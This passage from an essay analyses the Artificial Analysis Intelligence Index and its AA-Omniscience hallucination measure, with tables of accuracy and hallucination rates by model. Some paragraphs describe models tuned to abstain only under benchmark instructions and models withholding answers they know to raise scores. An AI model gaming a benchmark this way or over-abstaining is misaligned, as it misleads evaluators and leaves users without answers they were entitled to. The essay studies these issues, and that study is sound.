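A few index points matter a great deal at the top of the ranking. Kalai and colleagues' concern still applies to the other eight tests, which make up 85% of the index. If the same caution lowered the model's average score on those tests by about 5.3 points, the 4.5-point gain would disappear. But the instructions for *AA-Omniscience* encourage abstention, so a developer can train a model to abstain when given such instructions and guess otherwise. The model can then do well on *AA-Omniscience* while losing fewer points on the other tests, but its *AA-Omniscience* score becomes less informative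 about ordinary chats, where users rarely give such instructions.

The index has a stranger problem because the hallucination rate's denominator changes, as Artificial Analysis's December figures for Claude Fable 5.2 illustrate. Suppose the model learned the correct answers to the 9% of questions on which it now abstains or is only partly right, and made no new mistakes.

| | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Contribution to the index |
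|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 79% | 12% | 9% | 7.9 + 2.1 = 10.0 |
| After learning | 88% | 12% | 0% | 8.8 + 0 = 8.8 |

The model would answer more questions correctly and make no more errors, but its index score would fall by more than a point. This didn't matter much when models got half the questions wrong or left them unanswered, but it affects the current leader.

Artificial Analysis could fix the problem by replacing the hallucination rate with the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. With the same weights, Fable's contribution would rise from 12.3 to 13.2 when it learned the nine answers. Answering would raise a model's expected score whenever it was more than 33% sure, the same threshold as with a penalty of 0.5 for each wrong answer. A leaderboard operator that wanted models to be more cautious could increase the weight on errors.

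### Whether models changed after publication

The largest fall in hallucination soon after the launch of *AA-Omniscience* came from Google. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that the model's hallucination rate was 50%, down from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, with almost the same accuracy.

The table compares successive models from three developers. The shares of wrong answers and the two Fable models' hallucination rates are calculated from other published figures. Asterisks mark the two models tested on v1.1 of the test.

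| Model | Date of figures | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 53% | 50% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high)* | October 2026 | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
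| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 43% | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2* | December 2026 | 79% | 57% | 12% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than its predecessor and only one fewer correct answer. It evidently mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong. Under February's weights, the change added about 2.3 index points, more than half of the model's 4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6.

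OpenAI's results suggest the opposite, at least on the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 leads the index by 3 points despite a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Matching Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% without losing accuracy would have added about 2.3 points to GPT-5.5's lead, but it ranked first without them. Kalai and colleagues would predict this outcome, since strong results on other tests outweighed the hallucination measure.

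GPT-5.5 was still an improvement for anyone who relied on its answers. It gave about 12 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than GPT-5, mainly because it could answer more of them correctly. Similarly, among Claude models, Claude 4.1 Opus answered about two thirds of the questions and Fable 5.1 about nine tenths, yet Fable 5.1 made fewer mistakes.

None of this shows that the ranking caused developers to change their models. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released the week before *AA-Omniscience* launched, already had a hallucination rate of 51% at high effort, 30 points below GPT-5's. OpenAI's rate rose again after the public ranking launched. Google may also have settled much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's training before January, when the measure entered the index.

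Every developer could see the ranking at the same time, so there is no comparison group. They also had other reasons to reduce hallucinations, including customers' complaints and OpenAI's September 2025 paper. Anthropic used a net score in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that such measures were gaining acceptance but doesn't show what prompted Anthropic to use one. The measurements changed too, since Artificial Analysis replaced the grading model twice in 2026 and the question set once. The models in the table also ran at different effort levels.

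A developer could provide better evidence by training two versions of a model, one with the hallucination measure among its targets and one without. Outsiders could check whether a model that improved on *AA-Omniscience* also abstains more appropriately on tests that no popular ranking includes. If it doesn't, the developer has probably tuned it to the benchmark's format.

Ravikumar considers a related objection, that models have become more honest without any reform of the main benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro is evidence for this, because the right-or-wrong tests in the index hadn't changed. Ravikumar replies that training for honesty helps when a model recognizes its uncertainty, but probably not when it wrongly believes it knows the answer. This is a conjecture, and Ravikumar says it would be weakened if a model got less than 10% error on a test like AbstentionBench without any change in how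 benchmarks score abstention. Ravikumar would then consider rescoring a useful addition but no longer a necessity.

### What each approach costs

A composite index is quicker to change because one company controls it. Rescoring requires the maintainers of many tests to agree on a rule, and some popular tests no longer have active maintainers. But the index measures abstention only on factual questions that have answers. Rescored tests could also discourage bluffing in mathematics or science, where a model may fail for reasons other than a missing fact.

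Both approaches break comparisons with older results. Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of language model designs, found index pages for 87 of his 110 entries, but on November 2, 2026, only 15 had a total score under version 5. He keeps the scores from version 4.3.2 in a separate field. Ravikumar similarly suggests that rescored tests publish the new measures beside accuracy for a while, show where the rankings differ, and only then make the new score the main one.

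Disputes over weights are harder to settle. Artificial Analysis lists each change in its version history but doesn't explain there why accuracy should count twice as much as non-hallucination. The penalty in a rescored test raises the same difficulty, although readers can understand a penalty of 3 more easily than 5% of an index. Even people who write about the index can misread its parts. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news article that discloses Andrew Ng's investment in the company, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. By that definition, Gemini 3 Pro would have been right 54% of the time and wrong 88% of the time, which is impossible because the two add up to more than 100%.

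Over-abstention is the most serious drawback for users. In the example of the model that knows half the answers, guessing on the rest earns it 5.5 index points. It would score the same if it stopped guessing and withheld nine tenths of the answers it knew, with 0.5 points for accuracy and the full 5 for never being wrong. Under a net score, it could still withhold four fifths of what it knew and match its score from guessing. A good ranking doesn't help a user who gets "I don't know" to an easy question, although accuracy and the other tests in an index limit how far a developer would take abstention.

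The burden may also fall unevenly. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that abstains more on medical questions in Swahili than in English. This is reasonable if the model knows less in Swahili, but unfair if it could answer the questions equally well in both languages. An operator can check by matching questions by difficulty, then comparing the abstention rate and the accuracy of the answers the model gives in each language. If the model abstains more in Swahili and its Swahili answers are more accurate than its English ones, it is probably abstaining too much in Swahili.
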